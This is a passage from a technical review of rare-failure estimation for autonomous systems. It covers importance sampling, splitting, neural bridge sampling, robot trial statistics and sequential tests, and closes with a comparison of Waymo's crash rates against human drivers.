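A proposal can also miss one kind of failure entirely. Suppose the robot has to plug into a charger on the wall, so stopping more than 0.6 metres away also counts as a failure. This happens when the distance estimate is too short by more than 0.3 metres. By symmetry, p doubles to 0.0027. But the proposal centred at +0.3 produces an error below −0.3 only about once in a billion runs. An engineer who simulates 340 runs will get an estimate near 0.00135 with a calculated error of about 10%, and the data will not show that half of the failures are missing.

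The estimate is still unbiased in theory. If the one-in-a-billion run did occur, its weight would be more than 700,000, and the estimated "probability" would jump to over 2,000. Averaged over infinitely many repetitions, these jumps would make up for the missing half, but they are too rare for an engineer ever to see one.

Delecki and colleagues found this problem with a simulated pendulum that a controller balances upright while random torques push it. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and p is about 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, estimated from ten million plain Monte Carlo runs. They tested a version of the cross-entropy method, which fits a proposal to the runs that came closest to failing, draws new runs from it and repeats. In ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were 54% too low on average, and its proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction. The estimates varied by only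 about five percentage points, so anyone comparing them would have thought the method was accurate to about 10%. Plain Monte Carlo had a larger average error, 81%, but its estimates varied so much that nobody would have trusted any one of them.

A partial remedy is to draw some of the runs from P₀. Hesterberg (1995) showed in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* that this bounds the weights. If a tenth of the runs come from P₀, then q(x) is at least a tenth of p₀(x) everywhere, and no weight can exceed 10. This prevents infinite variance, but it does not ensure that the runs include the missing failures. In the charger example, the robot would stop too far away in about one run in 7,400, so a set of 340 runs would still miss this failure about 95% of the time.

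With bounded weights, an evaluator can at least calculate an upper bound that allows for what the sample may have missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that with confidence 1 − β, p is at most

m + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where m is the average weighted outcome, V is the sample variance and W is the largest possible weight. For 340 runs, a largest weight of 10 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.25. The bound is valid, but it is nearly a hundred times the true value of 0.0027.

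Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed to measure failures that somebody has located, but it does little to show that there are no others. Failures that the proposal does not target appear almost only in the runs drawn from P₀, so ruling them out takes at least as many runs as plain Monte Carlo would, unless the evaluator can assume something about how the safety margin behaves.

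Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on sets of starting states that were safe according to a simplified model. In the first test, a car has to brake behind another car. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². They first used a statistical classifier to locate the failing states, then used a proposal distribution that sampled those states more often. The true failure probability, estimated from 100 million runs with plain sampling, was 0.00845. The gap between the bound and this value shrank roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of samples, compared with 1/√n for the standard bound for plain sampling.

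The second test used a quadrotor with 12 state variables that has to stay within a range of heights, and it showed a much smaller gain. After a million runs, the new bound was 0.0138 and the standard bound was 0.0143, against a reference value of 0.0137. The classifier had missed some of the failures. Failures that occur in more than 1% of runs are also not very rare, and plain Monte Carlo can measure their rate to within 10% in about 7,200 runs.

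### Long runs and state-dependent proposals

The stopping example had one disturbance per run. A run with many steps has a disturbance at each step, and its weight is the product of all their ratios, so small changes compound. Suppose a run has 200 independent normal disturbances and the proposal shifts each one by 0.3 standard deviations. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is e¹⁸, about 66 million, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

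The method of Delecki and colleagues is designed to disturb the system only where a disturbance leads to failure. A neural network takes the current state and outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance. For the pendulum, it learned to push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right, which produces falls in both directions. The cross-entropy baseline used the same distribution in every state, so shifting it in one direction made falls in the other direction less likely.

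Training repeats these steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs with disturbances drawn from the current network.
2. Compare each new run with one from a stored set. Replace the stored run with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the new and stored runs.
3. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the stored runs more likely.

In step 2, the weights also include a factor that is close to 1 for failures and falls off quickly for safer runs. If the factor were 1 for failures and 0 for all other runs, almost every early run would have a weight of zero and the network would have nothing to learn from. The final estimate uses the ordinary weights of all the simulated failures. The terms for the robot's behaviour and the physics cancel in these weights, leaving only the probabilities of the disturbances, so the system under test can remain a black box.

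The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, as a percentage of the reference value from ten million plain runs.

| System | Random values per run | p | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 500 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
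| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The 6% for the pendulum is about as good as this test can show. Ten million runs contain only about 200 falls, so the reference value has an error of about 7%.

The learned proposals also show how the systems fail. For the F-16, the most damaging disturbance is an error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up, because it delays the manoeuvre. In the crossing example, the pedestrian slows down in front of the car and stays in its path for longer. However, the controllers for the pendulum and the car follow fixed rules, and the aircraft test assumed perfect perception, so the results give little evidence of how well the method handles the irregular errors of a neural network.

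### Multilevel splitting

Instead of looking for a good proposal in one go, multilevel splitting approaches the failures in stages. Reliability engineers call it subset simulation. It chooses a decreasing series of safety margins c₁ > c₂ > … > 0 and writes

p = P(f < c₁) × P(f < c₂, given f < c₁) × … × P(f < 0, given the last threshold).

For the stopping robot, one run in ten has a margin below 0.172 metres. Of those, one in ten has a margin below 0.067 metres, and of those, 13.5% hit the wall. The probability of hitting the wall is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.00135. Each of the three factors is large enough to measure with fairly few runs.

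The algorithm finds the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N disturbances from P₀, simulate them, and set c₁ so that a tenth of the runs have a lower margin.
2. Discard the other runs and copy the remaining ones until there are N again.
3. Change each copy slightly at random and simulate it. Keep the change only if the margin is still below c₁, and accept changes toward less likely disturbances only some of the time, so that the copies follow P₀ within the region. Repeat this several times.
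4. Set the next threshold from the new margins and continue until at least a tenth of the runs are failures.

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, divided into six levels that each have a probability of 0.1. By the formula for plain Monte Carlo, estimating the probability of one level with N samples has a relative variance of 9/N. If the levels are independent, these variances add up to approximately 54/N, compared with 10⁶/N for plain Monte Carlo. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5,400 samples per level. With ten random changes per copy at each of the five later levels, splitting takes about 275,000 simulations in total, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo. *SCARCE* (2026) shows that, in general, the computation needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p for splitting and with 1/p for plain Monte Carlo.

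The figure of 54/N is optimistic because copies of the same run remain similar for a while, especially if step 3 makes only a few changes. Splitting also relies on the safety margin shrinking as disturbances get closer to failures. If some failures are close only to disturbances with large margins, the first threshold eliminates those disturbances and the algorithm may never reach the failures. Its estimate will then be too low, as it would be with a proposal that leaves out a failure mode.

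*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' views on research methods, describes a method that learns a distribution of traffic scenarios from real data and then applies subset simulation to a black-box driving system. Practitioners at companies that test self-driving cars said they already used similar techniques in their scenario testing, but that the large number of scenario variables was a key limitation.

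### Neural bridge sampling

In 2020, Sinha and colleagues introduced neural bridge sampling, which combines splitting with gradients and neural networks. Splitting uses hard thresholds, so it discards a run with a margin just above c₁. Neural bridge sampling replaces the thresholds with a gradual penalty, called exponential tilting. At each stage it multiplies the density of every safe disturbance by exp(−λf(x)) and leaves the density of the failures unchanged. At λ = 0 this gives P₀, and as λ grows, the distribution approaches P₀ restricted to the failures.

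Let ρₖ be the tilted density at stage k, before rescaling, and let Zₖ be its total over all disturbances, so Z₀ = 1. Each stage has four parts.

- The algorithm picks the largest λ for which it expects Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ to stay above a fixed fraction, so that neighbouring distributions overlap. It then resamples the current disturbances, favouring those with low margins.
- It moves every sample by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the disturbance as a ball rolling across a landscape. The ground slopes down toward disturbances that are likely under P₀ and toward those with a lower safety margin, and a larger λ makes the second slope steeper. Each sample gets a random push, rolls for a while and stops at a new disturbance.
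- A normalising flow, which is a neural network that computes an invertible transformation, learns to turn the samples into a standard normal distribution. This step is called warping.
- The algorithm estimates the ratio Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ from the samples on both sides. It averages √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over the samples from stage k − 1, averages √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over those from stage k, and divides the first average by the second.

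The algorithm stops when enough of the samples are failures. It estimates p as the product of all the ratios and the final share of failures. For the stopping robot, if λ is 10 in the first stage and 50 in the second, the exact ratios are 0.0816 and 0.0394, and 42% of the final distribution consists of collisions. Multiplying the three gives 0.00135 again.

Many falsification tools simply follow the gradient of f down to a failure. This squeezes samples together, so their density no longer reflects how likely the disturbances are. Correcting for it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a simulator. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves samples in a way that preserves volume, so it needs no such correction.

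Warping helps because the ratio estimate is most accurate when neighbouring distributions overlap, and after the transformation they all resemble the same normal distribution. An invertible transformation does not change the Zₖ as long as the algorithm accounts for how it stretches the space. Warping also smooths the surface the ball rolls on. Training the flow requires no extra simulations, though computing the ratios in the transformed space requires a few.

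### Two rockets and two racing agents

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on rockets that have to land on a pad with a 15-metre radius. A hundred numbers describe the wind gusts during the flight. The researchers compared two designs with different thrust, since a stronger engine is safer but leaves less room for payload. They asked whether either design fails less than once in 100,000 landings.

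The second test used a racing game in which the agent's only input is the pixels on the screen. Two published agents, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer, both rely on neural networks and earn almost the same mean reward on randomly generated tracks, 903 and 899 respectively. A reward of 150 or less counted as a failure.

For each problem, every method had the same budget of between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations. The table shows the mean squared relative error over ten trials, where 1 means a typical error as large as p.

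| Problem | p | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling without warping | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional formula | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

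For the first rocket, neural bridge sampling had a typical error of about 10%, compared with 105% for plain Monte Carlo, which would produce only one or two failed landings in the same number of simulations. Both designs failed more often than the target of one in 100,000 landings, so the engineers would have to enlarge the pad or design a third rocket. Gusts at high and medium altitude caused most of the failures. The second rocket failed about ten times as often as the first, but its failures were more alike.

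In the racing results, the agent with the slightly higher average reward failed about 2.6 times as often, which is a strong reason to estimate failure rates. AttentionAgentRacer also had two distinct kinds of failure, while WorldModelRacer had only one. Both involved tracks whose shape changes sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

The estimates were much less accurate here, with typical errors of 48% and 35%, so a single estimate for each agent could easily put them in the wrong order. The game provides no gradients, and the researchers had to approximate them with a statistical model. The reference values are also rough, because they come from two million plain runs per agent, which at these rates contain about 50 failures for one agent and 19 for the other. Those counts are enough to show that the rates differ, but not to measure them precisely. For these two rows, Sinha and colleagues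 therefore reported only how much the estimates varied.

Splitting was hardly better than plain Monte Carlo on the racing game. It was worse on another problem, MountainCar, because the failures there form a very irregular region. These methods are unnecessary for simple problems. On the two-dimensional formula, plain Monte Carlo was more efficient whenever p was above about one in a thousand.

### A surrogate for all three black-box tasks

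If each simulation takes a lot of computation, even 50,000 runs may be too many. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a few hundred runs to train a surrogate that predicts whether a given disturbance causes a failure. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, as in Part-X, but it needs only a pass or fail result from each run, not a safety margin.

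In every round, the algorithm picks three new disturbances to simulate:

- one where the surrogate is most uncertain,
- one near the predicted boundary between failures and safe runs, and
- one drawn at random from the predicted failures, in proportion to P₀.

The first two choices initially favour disturbances that are likely under P₀, but this preference fades so that the search eventually covers the whole space. At the end, the failures found in simulation are the falsification result, and the algorithm picks out the most likely of them. To estimate p, the algorithm evaluates the surrogate at every point on a fine grid and adds up the P₀ weights of the points where the surrogate predicts failure.

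Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as part of an autonomous cargo plane's landing system. A flight simulator generated the images from the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed on 571 of 999 simulated images, whereas plain Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058 and had settled after just over 400 images. The researchers reported that the company building the plane was using the work to supplement its certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

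The 0.0058 is the probability that the network misses the runway in one image, not the probability of a failed landing, which depends on how long the misses last and how the rest of the system responds. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances.

The true value for the runway detector is unknown, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 runs, its errors on these problems were below 1%. On a problem with two separate failure regions, Moss and colleagues also tested each of the three selection rules alone, with 90 runs each time. Refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%, because the algorithm concentrated on one failure region. Exploring uncertain areas alone gave an error of 4.4%, close to the 3.6% for all three rules together, so the other two rules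 added little to the accuracy of the estimate of p. They mainly helped to find more failures and more likely ones.

All of these problems had only two variables. A grid with 500 points in each direction has 250,000 points in two dimensions and 125 million in three, so problems with more variables need a different way to compute p from the surrogate. The approach is also less rigorous than ordinary importance sampling, because if the surrogate wrongly classifies a region as safe, the final calculation does too, and no weight corrects the mistake.

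Benchmarks can establish the accuracy of a fast method only on systems that researchers can simulate ten million or a hundred million times, but engineers need fast methods when they can't run that many simulations. For a new system, they have to rely on indirect checks, such as running a falsification search first and making sure that the proposal distribution covers every kind of failure the search finds.

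### Generative models of failures

Much of the work since 2025 tries to make proposals flexible enough to cover several kinds of failure. A single normal distribution does this badly because, if it is wide enough to reach two separate failure regions, many of its samples fall into the gap between them. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates this problem and searches for failures in the simpler latent space of a normalising flow, where a basic proposal can match the failure regions more closely. It reports better performance than sampling the disturbances directly. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses several flows at once, so that each can specialise in a different region. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance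 sampling with the stages of subset simulation for the same purpose.

Flows suit this task because they give the exact density of every sample they generate, which the weight p₀(x)/q(x) requires. But they need failures to learn from. Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, consider cases with perhaps only seconds of data from a failure and tens of thousands of examples of normal operation. A flow trained on so little failure data tends to memorise its noise, while one kept too close to the distribution of normal data doesn't learn the failure at all. Their method, CALNF, adjusts the balance between these two problems during training. They used it to study how Southwest Airlines' schedule collapsed in 2022.

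Other researchers use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains one to generate collisions at a simulated four-way intersection, where a second car may arrive from any side and turn in any direction. A varied set of collisions is useful for debugging, but estimating p also requires the density of each generated scenario, which takes much more computation for a diffusion model than for a flow.

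*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) connects the two uses. It trains a diffusion model on ordinary runs, then steers it toward runs that a surrogate scores as less safe, using the same kind of exponential factor as neural bridge sampling. The paper proves that this steering is equivalent to importance sampling and makes failures more likely, provided the surrogate ranks runs reasonably well by how close they are to failing. The method is still mainly used for falsification, where a poor ranking wastes simulations but cannot produce a false failure rate because no rate is estimated.

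## Estimation from physical trials and field data

Every failure rate in the previous section is for a simulated robot. Trials on the physical robot avoid the simulator's errors. Evaluators run the robot, count the outcomes, and work out which true rates fit the count. But it is hard to run enough trials. A simulator can run a policy a million times, while after each physical trial somebody usually has to reset the scene and record what happened. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of robot arms often stop at 10 to 60 trials.

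### Eighteen successes in twenty trials

Suppose a robot arm completes its task in 18 of 20 trials. The observed success rate is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different. The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every true rate that the result does not make implausible. Its lower end is the rate p at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

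190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025.

This gives p = 0.683. The upper end, 0.988, is the rate at which 18 or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 68% to 99%, and the arm may fail as often as once in three attempts or as rarely as once in eighty. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the same observed rate, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

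A common approximation adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 77% to 103%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the approximate interval has zero width. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) warns that such intervals miss the true rate too often when it is close to 0 or 100%, and a safe robot's failure rate should be close to 0. The exact interval contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, for any number of trials. It uses the same binomial sum that Lin and Bansal used for learned certificates.

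### How laboratories break the assumptions

The exact interval requires independent trials, a fixed policy, and conditions drawn at random from the operating distribution P₀. In simulation, GS and colleagues get independent trials by resetting everything to a new random state before each run. This isn't quite possible in a physical laboratory, because motors warm up, grippers wear and the daylight changes.

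The choice of test conditions can cause larger errors. Suppose a laboratory tries a policy on five objects, 20 times each, and it succeeds all 100 times. If the trials were independent draws from P₀, the success rate would be at least 97%, with 95% confidence. But if success depends entirely on the object, the laboratory has made only five independent observations, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of 55% for new objects.

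*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats the limited number of tasks and the limited number of runs per task as separate sources of uncertainty. The method first calculates a lower bound on the policy's performance in each sampled task, then combines these bounds into a guarantee about how likely the policy is to perform well enough in a new task. Running the same few tasks more often improves the bound for each task but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having sampled so few tasks.

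The tasks also have to be a random sample, and they rarely are. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. No large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so they used this collection to approximate the objects they wanted to evaluate the policy on. Their results therefore hold for objects like these, and nobody knows how well they apply to a real kitchen.

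Researchers break the fixed-policy assumption when they adjust a policy between trials, or when they test several versions and report the best one. As with candidate certificates, the best version may have scored highest by luck, so researchers need to test it again in new trials.

### Counting safety violations separately

Most trials of robot policies measure whether the robot completed its task. An arm that freezes halfway fails without hurting anyone, and an arm that knocks a glass off the table before putting a plate in the rack may count as a success. The 90% in the example therefore does not measure the failure probability p, which is the probability of violating a safety specification.

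GS and colleagues point out the opposite problem, a policy that avoids every safety violation by ending each run immediately. To keep such a policy from passing as reliable, they count a run as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds its allowance of safety violations. But a high combined failure rate could come entirely from harmless failures, so a safety evaluation should also report violations separately. If none of the 20 trials had a violation, the exact 95% upper bound on p would be 14%, close to the rule-of-three estimate.

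The trials of robot arms described below all measure task performance, but the same statistical methods work for safety violations.

### Comparing two policies without a fixed number of trials

When engineers compare a new policy with an old one, running trials until the difference looks convincing raises the false-positive rate. Suppose the two policies are equally good, and a laboratory uses a standard test with a 5% false-positive rate. If it applies the test once, after all the trials, it wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. If it checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19%, because a lucky streak before any one of the checks can produce a false positive. The rate approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

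A sequential test allows a check after every trial. N-SCORE, the method of Snyder and colleagues, keeps a running total X that starts at 1. In each round both policies attempt the task once, and each receives a score between 0 and 1, r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one. N-SCORE then multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that it chose before the round, based on earlier results. If X reaches 20, the test stops and declares the new policy better. If that hasn't happened after a preset maximum number of rounds, the test ends without a decision.

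With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, falls by half when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins in a row for the new policy would be enough to conclude that it is better, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

X behaves like a gambler's money. If the new policy is no better than the old one, no choice of ξ makes the bets favourable, so a gambler who starts with 1 can't expect to leave with more than 1 on average. A gambler who walked away on reaching 20, and managed this more than once in 20 attempts, would beat that average. So the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the laboratory looks. (For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would be 100.)

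The 5% is the chance of declaring a policy better when it isn't, although the paper's theorem mistakenly states it as the chance that a declared improvement is false. Suppose only one new policy in ten is better, and the test detects 80% of those. In 100 comparisons, it would declare about eight real improvements and up to 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the declared improvements could be false.

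### How many trials N-SCORE saves

Snyder and colleagues replayed the results of an earlier study of robot arms, which compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one task each. The study included five simulated tasks, with 200 runs per policy, and five hardware tasks, with 50 runs per policy. The table shows how many runs each sequential test would have needed. STEP is an earlier test for results recorded only as success or failure. WSR is a more general betting method. Partial credit scores each run by the share of subtasks completed.

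| Test | Score | Simulated runs (of 2,000) | Hardware runs (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE | success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| WSR | partial credit | 604 | 260 |
| N-SCORE | partial credit | 598 | 286 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 70% fewer trials comes from simulation. On hardware, where trials are expensive, N-SCORE needed 43% fewer, and the older WSR method did slightly better. Most of the reduction came from partial credit rather than from the new test. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in a comparison of four policies from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced set of real-world evaluations. It distinguished all four after 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and still could not tell two of them apart.

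These percentages depend on the original plan of 50 trials per policy, which Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary. On one hardware task the test stopped after 12 trials of each policy. On another it reached no decision after all 50, which doesn't mean that the policies are equally good.

Partial credit also changes what the score measures, from how often a policy finishes the task to how much of the task it completes on average. A policy that always gets 90% of the way and never finishes has a higher average score than one that finishes 60% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, although someone who needs the task finished would choose the second.

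### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Simulated runs can make a small set of real trials more informative, provided the real trials also measure the simulator's error. SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues, runs the policy in n real situations and in simulated copies of the same situations. It also runs many more situations in simulation only. The simplest version of its estimate is

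average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of a thousand simulated runs. In 60 paired runs, it succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 78% in simulation. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 8 percentage points, so the estimate of the real success rate is 72%.

A constant error in the simulated scores does no harm, because the correction removes it. The precision of the estimate depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from pair to pair. With plenty of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is about Var(Y − f)/n, where Y is the real score and f the simulated one. Real trials alone give Var(Y)/n. If Y and f have the same variance, the simulator helps only if their correlation is above 0.5. The required correlation is lower if f varies less than Y, which is one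 reason to average several simulated runs for each real one. Badithela and colleagues averaged 20, with slightly different starting positions.

In the first SureSim experiment, a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate had to pick up other objects. The experiment used 60 objects with five real runs each, paired simulations, and up to 700 additional simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Combining real and simulated runs gave a 90% confidence interval for the average score that was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real runs alone. SureSim needed just over 25% fewer real objects than real runs alone would have needed for an equally narrow interval.

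The second experiment used π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, trained further on seven objects. Each trial placed a random object at one of four starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. Without the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no reduction. The simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position was the hardest, but it could not predict which objects the robot would drop at the other three.

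More simulation doesn't overcome this limit. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated runs, SureSim's interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000, because the correction could only be measured as precisely as the 60 pairs of real and simulated runs allowed. The rate of rare safety failures would be even harder to estimate. If the real robot never failed where the simulated one didn't in 60 pairs, such cases could still make up almost 5% of all runs.

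The guarantee also requires the real situations to be a random subset of all the simulated ones. In these experiments, the additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the 120 real ones. If the additional objects are easier or harder for the policy, the estimate shifts, and the shift can't be detected from the paired runs.

### Letting simulators place the bets

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without pairing. The method tests every possible value μ of the robot's true average score by betting against it. It keeps a separate total for each μ, starting at 1. After each real trial with score y, it multiplies that total by 1 + λ(y − μ), where λ is the stake. It rules out μ when the total reaches 20, and the values that remain form a 95% interval. As with N-SCORE, the experimenter can check the results after every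 trial.

The simulators only set the stake, and only real trials count as evidence. If the method is betting against a success rate of 50% and the simulators predict 90%, a stake of 1.6 is justified. Each success then multiplies the total by 1.8, and six in a row rule out 50%. With a cautious stake of 0.5, it would take 14 in a row. If the simulators are wrong and the robot fails a trial, the larger stake leaves a fifth of the total, while the smaller one leaves three quarters. A bad simulator therefore makes the interval wider but cannot make it invalid. The method can use many simulators at once and gives more weight to those that predict the real scores well.

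Chen and Weng report that their method's intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, in tests on synthetic data and physical robots. The reduction in width was 10% with at most 10 trials, 32% with at most 30, and 37% with at most 50. The 51.6% average includes comparisons with some weak methods. The robots included a humanoid following joystick commands and a four-legged robot that had to stay upright when pushed by a swinging pendulum.

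Chen and Weng had no simulator of the robot for the pendulum test or for a peg-in-hole task, so they used a bank of made-up score distributions covering many combinations of mean and variance. The bank contained no information about the robot, so the gains on these two tasks must come from better betting. For the humanoid, three variants of a physics simulator performed about as well as much larger made-up banks and narrowed the interval faster in the first few trials.

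### Where 275 million miles comes from

Cars on public roads supply far more data than any laboratory. The first section mentioned that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. The figure comes from the rule of three, with each mile as a trial. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the probability of a death in any one mile is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so the required distance is

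3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet with the human fatality rate would have three deaths on average in 275 million miles. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, the distance at which a fleet with the human rate would have a 5% chance of no more than one death. A fleet with a fifth of the human rate can also fail the test, because it still has a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

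Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide useful evidence sooner.

### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the crash record of its fleet and compares it with that of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven without a human driver for 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

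The table compares the number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The intervals are calculated with the human figure taken as exact, using the Poisson method, which applies to events over a distance as the exact binomial interval applies to repeated trials. Waymo's own intervals for the reductions also include uncertainty in the human rate, but this makes little difference when the human data cover billions of miles.

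| Type of crash | Expected from humans | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
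| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

The reductions are too large to be chance. The figure for serious crashes is the least certain because it is based on three events, so reclassifying even one crash would noticeably change the rate. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it lists the severity as unknown when it can't get one in time. The category also combines deaths with serious injuries, so the total can't be compared directly with the 275-million-mile figure.

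Researchers outside Waymo found a similar figure for injuries. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's fleet for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the results for about 50 million driverless miles. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers, and all crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68% less frequent. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, which gives a Poisson interval of about 60% to 76%. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the fleet drove few miles.

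The IIHS results also help explain why rear-end collisions show the smallest reduction. Better driving can more easily prevent a car from hitting the vehicle ahead than from being hit from behind. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### The choice of human baseline

People and companies report crashes differently. US regulators require Waymo to report any contact, while people often don't call the police after a minor crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites 797 reported crashes in six months. In 41% of the reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph.

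Waymo tries to make its crash data comparable with the human data by counting only the more serious kinds of crash. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected for underreporting, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

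Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed minor crashes from the company reports, keeping only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The 68% figure depends on those judgements. The analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish and on the companies' own crash reports. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

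Waymo's human baseline covers everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, and is weighted toward the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Infobae reports the objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with this average mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, for which the average is the right comparison. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to welcome the cars, but the average is the wrong comparison for a sober person with a new car. A baseline of alert, sober drivers would be better for that person, though Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

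The comparison still doesn't account for crashes being more frequent late at night, because the human mileage is available only as a yearly average. To match the police data, it also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as one where the car brakes suddenly and causes two others to collide. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the record may not apply elsewhere.

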